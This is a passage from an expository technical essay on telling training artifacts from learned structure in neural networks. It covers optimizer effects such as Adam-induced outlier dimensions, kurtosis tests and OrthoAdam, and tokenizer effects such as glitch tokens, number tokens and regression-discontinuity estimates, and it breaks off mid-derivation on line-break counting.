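The calculation assumes that the interpreter counts every run, including those that looked odd. When Zhong and colleagues mapped where clocks and pizzas occur, they plotted only networks with circular embeddings and perfect accuracy. Their map is reasonably reliable for those networks, but it doesn't predict what a new run will produce.

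This method also assumes that the runs are independent, and a shared setting can break that assumption without anyone noticing. Researchers had used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 with some success. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that all its SAEs had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on that.

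Training runs share an optimizer more often than any other setting. He and colleagues trained their modular addition networks with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained theirs with Adam. Agreement among hundreds of such networks is no evidence against an effect of Adam, just as agreement among microscopists was no evidence against an effect of the fixative they all used. A proof by He and colleagues is more useful here because it predicts single-frequency neurons under an idealized form of plain gradient descent, though only in a simplified network. No comparable proof exists for the outlier dimensions of language models. If Adam causes those dimensions, they will appear with every seed as long as the experimenter uses Adam.

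## Change the optimizer

To learn what Adam contributes to a network, researchers have to retrain the network with an optimizer that lacks the property of Adam they suspect. They have done this most thoroughly for outlier dimensions in the residual stream, where they can use a symmetry argument to predict which optimizers will produce outliers.

### Which optimizers favour single axes

The residual stream $x$ has no natural axes, because we can rotate it to $Rx$ and replace each matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads it with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ without changing the result: $W_{\text{in}}R^\top R x = W_{\text{in}}x$. The rotated network computes the same function, but a large value in one coordinate of $x$ is spread over many coordinates of $Rx$.

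Training could still favour one of these equivalent networks over another. Suppose we apply a rotation $R$ to the weights $\theta$ before training. The gradient rotates with them, from $g$ to $Rg$, so one step of SGD gives

$$R\theta - \alpha R g = R(\theta - \alpha g)$$

Rotating the coordinates of the weights rotates every step SGD takes but otherwise leaves it unchanged. The same is true of SGD with momentum, which only adds up past gradients. This property is called rotational equivariance. Gaussian starting weights are equally likely in every orientation, so if the architecture is also symmetric under rotation, SGD is as likely to end at any rotated version of a network as at the network itself. An outlier would then line up with a single coordinate only by chance.

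Adam lacks this property. Its first step depends only on the sign of each weight's gradient, so the gradient (3, 4) gives a step along (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient has the coordinates $(7/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2)$, or about (4.95, 0.71). Both are positive, so Adam again moves equally far along both axes. In the original axes, this new step points along (0, 1), so the choice of axes has changed Adam's direction by 45 degrees.

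Muon should behave more like SGD than Adam when the residual stream is rotated. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Adam rescales a gradient matrix entry by entry, while Muon rescales it along its singular directions, which the matrix stretches independently. If the averaged gradient is $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon steps along roughly $UV^\top$, which gives all these directions equal strength. Rotating the stream by $R$ turns $M$ into $RM = (RU)\Sigma V^\top$ and the step into $RUV^\top$, so the step rotates with the network. However, engineers typically still use Adam for the embeddings and biases when they train a model with Muon. Embeddings write directly into the residual stream, so the model could still acquire special coordinates through them.

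### Kurtosis as a test for special axes

To test these predictions, an experimenter needs a number that is high when activations line up with the axes. For one token's activation vector, with coordinates $x_1,\dots,x_D$ and mean $\mu$, the kurtosis is

$$K = \frac{\tfrac1D\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\tfrac1D\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Elhage and colleagues reasoned that without a privileged basis, each feature should point in a random direction. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like samples from a Gaussian. The coordinates of a sum of such features do too, so their kurtosis should be about 3. The researchers averaged the kurtosis over many tokens.

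Suppose a vector has 999 Gaussian coordinates with variance 1 and one coordinate with the value 20. The fourth powers average about $(999\times3+160{,}000)/1000 \approx 163$ and the squares about $(999+400)/1000 \approx 1.40$, so the kurtosis is about $163/1.40^2 \approx 83$. A random rotation preserves the vector's length, but the large component now typically adds only about $20/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.63$ to each coordinate, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. Kurtosis therefore detects a large component only when it lies along an axis.

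Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, point out that kurtosis also depends on the model's width, $D$. A vector dominated by one coordinate has a kurtosis of roughly $D$, so wider models can reach higher values, and the same value can mean different things in models of different widths. A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the axes are ordinary, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, features that lie on the axes would also give 3 if their activations were Gaussian.

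A direction can also matter to the network without lying on an axis. Guda describes experiments that scrambled the most variable directions perpendicular to the direction of the token a model was about to predict. This changed the generated text at about the first token on average, compared with about the 23rd when a random subspace was scrambled. A kurtosis test does not measure this kind of structure.

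### Rotating the model during training

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions, and the kurtosis of its activations was far above 3. When they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell almost exactly to 3.

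LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy-tailed activations, since it subtracts the average over the coordinates and then scales each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that divides by the root mean square and applies a single learned scale, so it works the same way however the coordinates are rotated. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed.

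When they rotated the finished model's weights to test numerical precision, they checked only the forward pass. Rounding errors in the gradients might still have created the outliers during training, which is why they also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers:

- In the shared-rotation model, every layer used the same rotation. All the layers computed in one set of axes but exchanged information through another.
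- In the independent-rotations model, each read from the stream and each write to it had its own rotation, so no two layers shared a set of axes.

Both models had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream. But when Elhage and colleagues looked at the activations in the layers' own axes, the shared-rotation model's heavy tails reappeared at nearly their original strength. The independent-rotations model had only slightly heavy tails in those axes, mostly in early layers.

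The outliers had followed the axes in which the layers' weights were written. In the second model, a single layer has only a small effect, and strong outliers form when all the layers share the same axes. Adam normalizes gradients along those axes, which makes it the obvious candidate for the cause. But Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had ruled out other causes without trying a different optimizer, and they allowed that some unidentified mechanism might also contribute.

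### Replacing Adam

Two researchers later trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple, computer-written children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis quickly passed 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training under SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a model this small.

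Since the losses were equal, the SGD model did not lack outliers merely because it had learned less. The extra steps gave outliers more time to form, which strengthens the result. The researchers guessed that outliers would persist if a model were trained with Adam and then switched to SGD, since SGD is biased neither toward the axes nor against them. If they are right, the test works only when each optimizer starts from random weights.

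Comparisons based on fine-tuning are weak evidence. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon through small added matrices. On four benchmarks, the Muon versions had lower activation kurtosis, although their weight distributions were nearly identical to those of the Adam versions. On another benchmark, kurtosis was slightly higher with Muon. Most of what is measured in a model fine-tuned this way was there before fine-tuning began.

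Kaul and colleagues took a different approach and changed Adam's axes while keeping its speed. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation $Q$, computes Adam's step from the rotated gradient, and rotates the step back:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, Q^\top \operatorname{Adam}(Q g_t)$$

Each set of weights has its own $Q$. OrthoAdam still has preferred axes, but they are random and differ between weight matrices, so the layers have no common coordinate to reinforce. This is similar to the independent rotations of Elhage and colleagues, except that the rotations are in the optimizer rather than the network.

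The table shows results for a GPT-2-style model with about 130 million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The modified softmax lets an attention head attend to nothing. Normalization layers usually use a per-coordinate scale, but a single scale keeps the architecture symmetric.

| Optimizer | Normalization scale | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
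| Adam | Single | Modified | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | Single | Modified | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | Single | Modified | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as long | Single | Modified | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Modified | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Standard | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Per coordinate | Modified | 26.7 | 380.9 |

SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam but still produced almost no outliers. Its kurtosis was 5.0, so averaging the gradient does not seem to be enough to create them. RMSProp divides each gradient by its typical size, as Adam does, but keeps no running average of the gradient itself. Its kurtosis of 70.5 suggests that the division is enough to create outliers.

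OrthoAdam matched SGD's low kurtosis at nearly the same perplexity as Adam and with no extra steps, but only in the altered architecture. With a separate scale for each coordinate, kurtosis rose to 381. This makes sense because each scale is tied to one coordinate however the optimizer treats the weights, so the symmetry argument no longer applies. Elhage and colleagues had seen no benefit from a single scale when they trained with Adam, whereas Kaul and colleagues saw kurtosis fall from 230 to 140. The single scale did not come close to removing the outliers in either study.

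Kaul and colleagues describe the concentration of attention on the first token and the outliers as unrelated phenomena that need separate remedies, but their larger experiments only partly support this. In the GPT-2-style model, OrthoAdam alone reduced kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 for tokens after the first, though it left the first token's kurtosis at 446. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone barely changed kurtosis, from 170.0 to 169.5. When they also changed the softmax, it fell to 6.9. In that model at least, the optimizer's effect depended on which softmax was used.

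The result held in a 1.4-billion-parameter model with both changes. Kurtosis after the first token fell from 351.9 to 3.0, and perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the ordinary model. The outliers also make a model harder to compress. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity by about 3,564 in the ordinary model, but by only 0.2 in the model without outliers.

Kaul and colleagues ran SGD only in the altered architecture, so their table cannot show whether SGD would have been enough in an ordinary one.

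### Why the values are large, and why they sit on an axis

Kurtosis alone cannot show whether OrthoAdam removed the large component of the residual stream or only turned it away from the axes. In the 130-million-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 432 with Adam to 43.5 with OrthoAdam. A change of direction alone could explain a drop of this size if the stream has 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2. A component of length 432 that points in a random direction then has coordinates with a standard deviation of $432/\sqrt{768} \approx 15.6$, and the largest of them is typically about 50. Comparing the lengths of the vectors, or their leading principal components, would distinguish the two possibilities.

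Several proposed causes of outliers make more sense as explanations of their size than of their alignment. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that networks need outliers to rescale their activations. Most normalization layers divide a vector by its root mean square, so one large value shrinks all the others. If a vector has 1,000 coordinates equal to 1 and one of them rises to 100, the root mean square rises from 1 to about 3.3, and normalization shrinks the other 999 coordinates to about 0.3.

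Rescaling works equally well whichever direction the large component points, since the root mean square depends only on the vector's length. Rescaling could therefore explain why a network grows a large component, while Adam explains why that component lies along a single coordinate. A per-coordinate scale connects the two explanations, because it lets the network shrink the outlier coordinate after using it for rescaling.

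The evidence for rescaling comes from three versions of a 24-billion-parameter model. In the ordinary version, outliers grew rapidly early in training and then declined as the learning rate fell. The second version had a learned gate in its normalization, which gave it another way to rescale, and its activations stayed small throughout training. In the third version, which had learned scales before normalization, outliers surged during the first tenth of training and then faded as some of the scales grew large. The extreme values had moved from the activations into the weights, so someone who checked only the activations would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer relied on outliers. Reducing the numbers to 4-bit precision lowered the third model's scores by 2.76 points, compared with 1.23 for the gated model.

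Other changes to the architecture have removed outliers. *μnit Scaling* (2025) describes a scheme that keeps weights and activations at a standard size so that models can train with 8-bit numbers. Models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had outliers at the inputs to their attention and MLP layers under conventional scaling but not under this scheme. The paper does not identify the mechanism.

Before anyone had tested the optimizer, *Outlier Suppression* (2022) traced part of the problem to LayerNorm's per-coordinate scales, which amplified the outliers. It also noted that separator tokens and commas had especially extreme values, and suggested that the uneven frequency of tokens in the training text might be responsible. This could explain why some tokens have larger outliers than others, but frequency alone doesn't explain why outliers appear in particular coordinates.

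*S2D* (2026) argues that the directions of outliers carry meaning while their extreme size is mostly an artifact of optimization. It cites the rotation experiments as proof that networks do not need the outliers, but rotation preserves length, so those experiments show only that networks do not need the outliers to lie on an axis. *S2D* also cites more direct evidence about size, from work that linked outliers to the large effective learning rates Adam gives some weights and reduced the outliers by making Adam less adaptive.

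The alignment with single coordinates fits the definition of a training artifact well because it disappears when an experimenter changes the optimizer's axes, while the loss stays nearly the same. The large component itself may have a function, and ablation can test whether a particular model relies on it.

### What else changes with the optimizer

An optimizer could also affect which features a network learns, and not only how they line up with the axes. The comparison of Muon with Adam in GPT-2 relied on effective rank, which researchers compute from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of a layer's activations over many inputs:

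$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10. If one direction holds 91% of the total and the other nine hold 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.65, although the activations still span ten dimensions.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* also reports effective ranks of 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam for a small image transformer. Adam's low figure might partly reflect outliers rather than less learning, because a single large component present on every input would by itself push the effective rank towards 1. Repeating the calculation after subtracting the average activation and removing the outlier dimensions would help show how much of the gap they explain.

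The same paper tested the networks on images degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion. Muon had the best average in both image architectures, though SGD slightly beat it on blur and digital distortion in ResNet-18, a convolutional network. SGD also beat Adam in ResNet-18 but lost to it in the transformer, so any claim that one of those two learns better features depends on the architecture.

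Muon's features also transferred better. The researchers froze each image network, trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer, and tested it on satellite images, food, flowers and cars. Muon matched or beat both other optimizers on all four tasks in both architectures. The researchers fine-tuned all the language models with Adam, so that the fine-tuning optimizer could not account for the difference. The models originally trained with Muon ended with lower perplexity on three sets of instructions.

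Each optimizer had the same training budget, so the losses could differ here too. A theorem in the same paper avoids this problem by comparing optimizers when their training loss first falls to a given level. It covers a one-layer classifier whose inputs combine a feature shared by a group of classes, such as dogs, with one specific to each class, such as beagles. At a given loss, Muon separates the correct class from the closest competing class by a wider average margin than Adam does. Its margin is also wider than that of plain gradient descent, except at extremely low losses. However, the proof assumes a linear model, idealized inputs and optimizers without momentum.

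Optimizers should also differ in how they learn rare facts. Suppose a gradient matrix contains a common association with strength 10 and a rare one with strength 0.1, along separate singular directions. SGD moves 100 times as far along the first as along the second, while Muon moves equally far along both. Adam would also move equally far along both if each association occupied its own entry in the matrix, but not in general if they were spread over many entries.

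*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports a pattern consistent with this. Muon's advantage came mainly from MLP layers and from the matrices that determine what an attention head copies. The singular values of weight matrices were nearly equal after training with Muon and uneven after training with Adam. Researchers who varied the width of MLP layers found that, for rare tokens, the number of directions in use grew roughly as width to the power 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon. Doubling the width gave about 36% more directions with AdamW and about twice as many with Muon.

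In that work, some AdamW models trained for longer matched the perplexity of models trained with versions of Dion, an optimizer related to Muon. The activation spectra still differed sharply, so a difference in loss cannot explain the whole effect. Effective rank doesn't show whether the network uses anything in the extra directions, because it counts noise as well as learned information.

Optimizers also affect the path the weights take during training. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, trained a 51-million-parameter transformer with AdamW and saved its weights every 200 steps. In each layer, a single direction accounted for 78 to 81% of the squared distance from the starting weights. Replacing AdamW with SGD changed the geometry of the path even at equal validation loss, so Xu concludes that AdamW creates a dominant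 direction of drift.

A random walk gives almost the same percentage. If a point takes many equal steps in unrelated random directions through a space with millions of dimensions, the leading direction accounts for $8/\pi^2$, or about 81%, of its squared distance from the start. The figure of 78 to 81% is therefore not evidence of a preferred direction. Xu also describes the SGD paths as nearly straight, so they too have one dominant direction. The comparison between optimizers supports a narrower claim, that AdamW's path bends through more dimensions than SGD's.

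### Neurons are a different case

The symmetry argument does not apply inside an MLP layer. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, their outputs are (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the inputs become $(0, -\sqrt2)$ and the nonlinearity gives (0, 0), which is still (0, 0) after we rotate back. The rotated layer computes a different function, and changing the surrounding matrices generally cannot correct this.

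The architecture therefore makes individual neurons special whichever optimizer trains them. Interpretable features that line up with neurons are not a sign of a training artifact, although features that line up with coordinates of the residual stream would be. Alignment with neurons is not guaranteed, since a network could represent features as arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

Until recently, most interpreters thought networks did that. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was too pessimistic. A 2023 project had found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. In the newer model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones.

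The essay describes how Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older image network in which interpreters had found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata added newer architectural features, kept the size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If this holds up, the earlier mixtures came largely from the architecture, not from a shortage of neurons.

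The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the interpreter includes. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as one job that grew in steps, while a stricter judge might count two. He warns against treating the 90% as precise and describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

Other researchers have avoided part of this problem by measuring how neurons affect the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts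 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. As they explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so its contribution is easier to describe than the full range of inputs that activate it.

Neurons may also be sparse enough to trace a computation through them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features, and they don't require training an SAE. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given short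 written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

To test how far the sparsity result extends, a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Following the whole computation on one token therefore involves about 20 times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest.

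The reply also found that the model studied by Tigges and colleagues kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, once the count included an expert that is always on. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective.

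These measurements on finished language models cannot show how much the optimizer contributed, because each model has only one training history. Each neuron has its own weights, so Adam's per-weight updates also act along the neurons' axes and may strengthen an alignment that the architecture already encourages. An experimenter could test this by training small models to equal loss with Adam, OrthoAdam and SGD, then comparing how well short descriptions predict their neurons' activity. The experimenter should also score random combinations of neurons in each model, in case one optimizer makes every direction easier to describe.

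### Controls for an optimizer swap

Changing the optimizer tends to change other things too, most importantly how much the network has learned. The two runs usually can't be matched on both loss and number of steps, since SGD may need 8 or 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss. It is best to save checkpoints throughout both runs and plot the structure against the loss. If outliers are already present in the Adam run at a loss that the SGD run later passes without developing any, neither undertraining nor a lack of steps can explain their absence under SGD.

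Each optimizer also needs its own learning rate, because a rate that works for Adam can make SGD diverge or make little progress. The comparison of Muon with Adam and SGD tuned the learning rate and schedule separately for each optimizer and repeated the runs with three seeds.

Tuning the learning rate $\alpha$ separately for each optimizer also changes the strength of weight decay. In AdamW, each step multiplies every weight by $1-\alpha\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay setting. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to about 37% of its size in 10,000 steps. With SGD at $\alpha = 0.1$ and the same $\lambda$, it shrinks that far in 100 steps. Instead of using the same $\lambda$ for both networks, the experimenter can match $\alpha\lambda$ or, better, repeat the comparison without weight decay.

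Some implementations of plain Adam add weight decay to the loss gradient. Adam then divides the decay by each weight's typical gradient size, so weights with small gradients decay faster. This effect also depends on the axes, and it disappears under SGD, where adding decay to the gradient shrinks all weights at the same rate. A difference between an Adam run and an SGD run could therefore come from how Adam scales the loss gradient or from how it scales the decay.

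Setting $\beta_2$ to zero in Adam does not turn off its adaptivity. The second average becomes the square of the current gradient, so Adam divides its average gradient by the size of the latest one. If the average is 0.01 and the latest gradient is 0.00001, the weight moves 1,000 times as far as usual. Kaul and colleagues describe this setting as similar to SGD with momentum, which does not do this division, but they ran SGD itself for their comparison.

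In Xu's experiment, the weights ended 106 to 128 units from their starting point when $\beta_2$ was between 0.80 and 0.99. With $\beta_2 = 0$, they ended 211,694 units away, and the best accuracy on a memory task fell from as much as 95% to 0.5%. The share of movement along the leading direction also dropped, from about 68% to 52%, which Xu takes as support for the role of adaptive scaling. But the network with $\beta_2 = 0$ failed to train, so the drop may have many other causes. The runs with $\beta_2$ from 0.99 down to 0.80 are more informative. Across them, the share fell only from 68% to 63%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 68%.

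## Change how the text is cut: tokenizers, context windows and truncated gradients

Engineers usually keep the same tokenizer, context window and gradient truncation in every run, so the effects of these choices, like those of the Adam optimizer, can recur with every seed. Researchers look for these effects by retraining the network with the token boundaries, window edges or truncation points in different places.

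### How a tokenizer cuts words and numbers

The most common method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), builds a vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single characters or bytes, then repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. Frequent words usually end up as one token and rare words as several.

When "dogs" is split into two tokens, "dog" and "s", a model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but has to combine the two pieces. A single token for "dogs" avoids that step, but the model must then learn separately that the word is a plural. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) use this example in *TokSuite* and add that most tokenizers split text at spaces before merging, so even a pair as frequent as "New York" cannot become one token. GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes, so "1337" becomes "133"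 and "7", while other tokenizers split every number into single digits.

A feature that is active on only one token may reflect little more than the vocabulary, and SAEs find such features even in random networks. When a word spans several tokens, the network has to combine them before it can use what it has learned about the word, so we expect the early layers to do some of this combining. Altıntaş and colleagues cite a comparison that fits this expectation. The models mT5 and ByT5 share an architecture and training data, but ByT5, which reads single bytes, needs more layers to encode information about word forms.

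### Tokens that barely occur in training

Engineers typically build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller dataset than the one used to train the model, as *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains. A string that was frequent in the tokenizer's dataset may be almost absent from the model's. The model then has a token it hardly trained on, called an under-trained or glitch token.

We can work out what happens to a token $i$ that never occurs in training. Its input vector takes part in no computation, so it gets no gradient and keeps its random starting value, apart from any weight decay. Its output vector $u_i$, which the model uses to compute the token's probability $p_i$, does get a gradient. If $h$ is the final value of the residual stream, this gradient is

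$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ comes next and 0 otherwise. For an absent token $y_i$ is always 0, so each step of SGD moves $u_i$ by $-\alpha p_i h$. The output vectors of all absent tokens therefore drift in roughly the same direction, away from the average $h$. An interpreter who groups tokens by their output vectors could find a tight cluster of unrelated strings and look for a shared meaning, when the strings share only their absence from the training text.

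*Fishing for Magikarp* describes automated ways to find such tokens and applies them to many open models. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) tests suspected tokens by asking a model to repeat them, spell them or give their length. Models often omit the token from their answer. Glitch tokens are still a problem, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes to repair them in finished models by retokenizing the text locally.

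An odd input vector of this kind is among the clearest training artifacts, because its form comes from initialization rather than the task. Anyone with access to the training text can check this by counting how often the token occurs.

### The same characters as one token or two

Tokenization also affects strings that the model has trained on many times. Simply comparing strings inside the vocabulary with strings outside it would be misleading, because the ones inside are more frequent. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, solved this by using the order in which BPE adds pieces. If the vocabulary has room for 32,000 merges, the 32,000th string gets in and the 32,001st does not, although the two are almost equally frequent. A sudden jump at the cut-off in how well the model predicts strings must then come from the vocabulary. Economists call this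 approach a regression discontinuity design. The fitted model is

$$Y(r) = f(r) + \psi\,W(r)$$

where $r$ is a string's rank, $Y$ is the average log-probability that the language model gives to its characters, and $f$ is a smooth trend. $W$ is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the others, so $\psi$ is the size of the jump.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the cut-off and −10.60 just outside it. This drop of 2.88 means the probability fell by a factor of $e^{2.88}$, or almost 18. The drop was about 1, a factor of 2.7, in a model with 850 million parameters, and similar in one with 340 million, so increasing model size may not eliminate it.

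A perfect model would show no jump, while an untrained model that gives every token the same probability shows a large one. The untrained model gives a string a negative log-probability of $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$ when it is one token and twice that when it is two. In the smaller model, the jump fell steeply over the first 2,000 training steps and then slowly grew again while the model's predictions improved, so longer training does not necessarily remove the tokenizer's influence.

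An interpreter could apply the same method to internal measurements, for example by comparing how early a probe can read the meaning of strings on either side of the cut-off. This requires no retraining if the list of strings that would have come next is available. Developers rarely publish that list, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own tokenizers and models.

Altıntaş and colleagues swapped the whole tokenizer. They trained 14 models with about a billion parameters each, using the same architecture and mixture of data but a different existing tokenizer for each model. Any token that two models shared had the same starting vector in both. The researchers tested the models on simple questions and then on versions of the same questions with typing errors, missing accents and similar changes. On average, the most robust model lost 17% of its accuracy on the altered questions and the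 least robust lost 27%. The byte-level model lost 22%. When the researchers trained models of three sizes with one tokenizer, the smallest and the middle one lost 26% and the largest, with 7 billion parameters, lost 22%. The choice of tokenizer therefore made more difference than a 23-fold increase in size. But the 14 tokenizers differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which property was responsible.

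Differences between models trained with different tokenizers are easier to interpret when compared with differences between seeds. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports on 123 models trained with 54 tokenizers. In every language, changing the tokenizer affected the loss more than changing the seed did. The best tokenizer for one language was often not the best for another. Tokenizer rankings for two languages had an average correlation of only 0.418, where 1 means identical order.

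### When 0 to 999 are single tokens

Number tokens are a good test of whether a structure is a learned computation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) analyzed the vectors that GPT-J, an open language model, uses to represent the whole numbers from 0 to 360, each of which is one token. The vectors had strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Their positions along the direction of greatest variation also had a sharp break at 100, where numbers gain a third digit.

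Periods like these look as if the model learned them for arithmetic, since a component with period 10 could encode a number's last digit. Fu, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) on models with about 300 million parameters, using a tokenizer in which every number from 0 to 999 is one token. The periodic peaks appeared in every kind of network they trained. They also appeared, with no network involved, in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because round numbers are common.

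A probe separated the networks much better than the peaks did. It had to read a number's remainder after division by $T$ from the number's vector, and Fu and colleagues corrected its accuracy for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

A transformer reached a $\kappa$ of 85% for the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed at chance although its peak at period 10 was larger. A peak shows only that the average vectors for different last digits differ. If the vectors for 7, 17, 27 and so on are widely scattered around their average, a linear probe may still be unable to distinguish them from the vectors for other numbers. The periodic peaks are therefore weak evidence of learned arithmetic, and the frequency count serves as a null for them.

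Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone. In one version the numbers had up to nine digits and so up to three tokens. To add 745,812 and 318,460, such a network first has to add the last groups, 812 and 460. The sum is 1,272, so the last output token is 272, with 1 to carry. In general each output token is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the carry, so the network has to learn modular addition. In the other version every number and every sum was at most 999 and fitted into one token. Nothing ever wraps around, and the task gives no reason to learn remainders.

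With nine digits, networks trained with Muon and with AdamW all developed the same periods, and probes recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With three digits, the periods varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one seed eventually generalized to new sums and the other never did.

Fu and colleagues conclude that tokenization determines whether the structure forms. Their explanation is convincing, but their comparison changes the task as well as the tokenizer. The three-digit task has only about 500,000 different problems, each of which the network saw about 1,000 times, while the nine-digit task has vastly more. A cleaner experiment would keep the three-digit problems and split the numbers into single-digit tokens.

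They also changed the base the numbers were written in. In networks trained on six-digit addition in base 10, probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they could read the remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance. Addition is the same in every base, so the periods come from the way the numbers are written.

The direction in which a tokenizer groups digits also matters. According to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so the token "123" stands for 1,230 at the start of 1234, 12,300 at the start of 12345 and 123,000 at the start of 123456. The network has to compute the number's length to determine the token's value. Any machinery for that would be unnecessary if the tokenizer grouped digits from the right.

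*Tokenization counts* (2024) reports an early test that needed no retraining: adding commas to the numbers given to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right. The models' arithmetic improved considerably. With the usual grouping, their errors had followed regular patterns, which suggests that they used a systematic procedure rather than a rough guess. The result shows that the models' arithmetic depended on how digits were grouped at the time of use, but it doesn't show what a model trained with digits grouped from the right would have learned. Commas also add tokens and therefore computation, so a good control adds the same number of separators in the wrong places.

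### Counting characters to break a line

Many documents wrap lines at a fixed maximum width, so a model predicting their text has to predict where each line ends. The position of the break depends on the number of characters in the line, but the model receives tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks reliably at every width.

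The model has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. If token $i$ has $\ell_i$ characters and the line has $n$ tokens so far, we can write the sum as

$$\sum_i \ell_i = 4n + \sum_i (\ell_i - 4)$$

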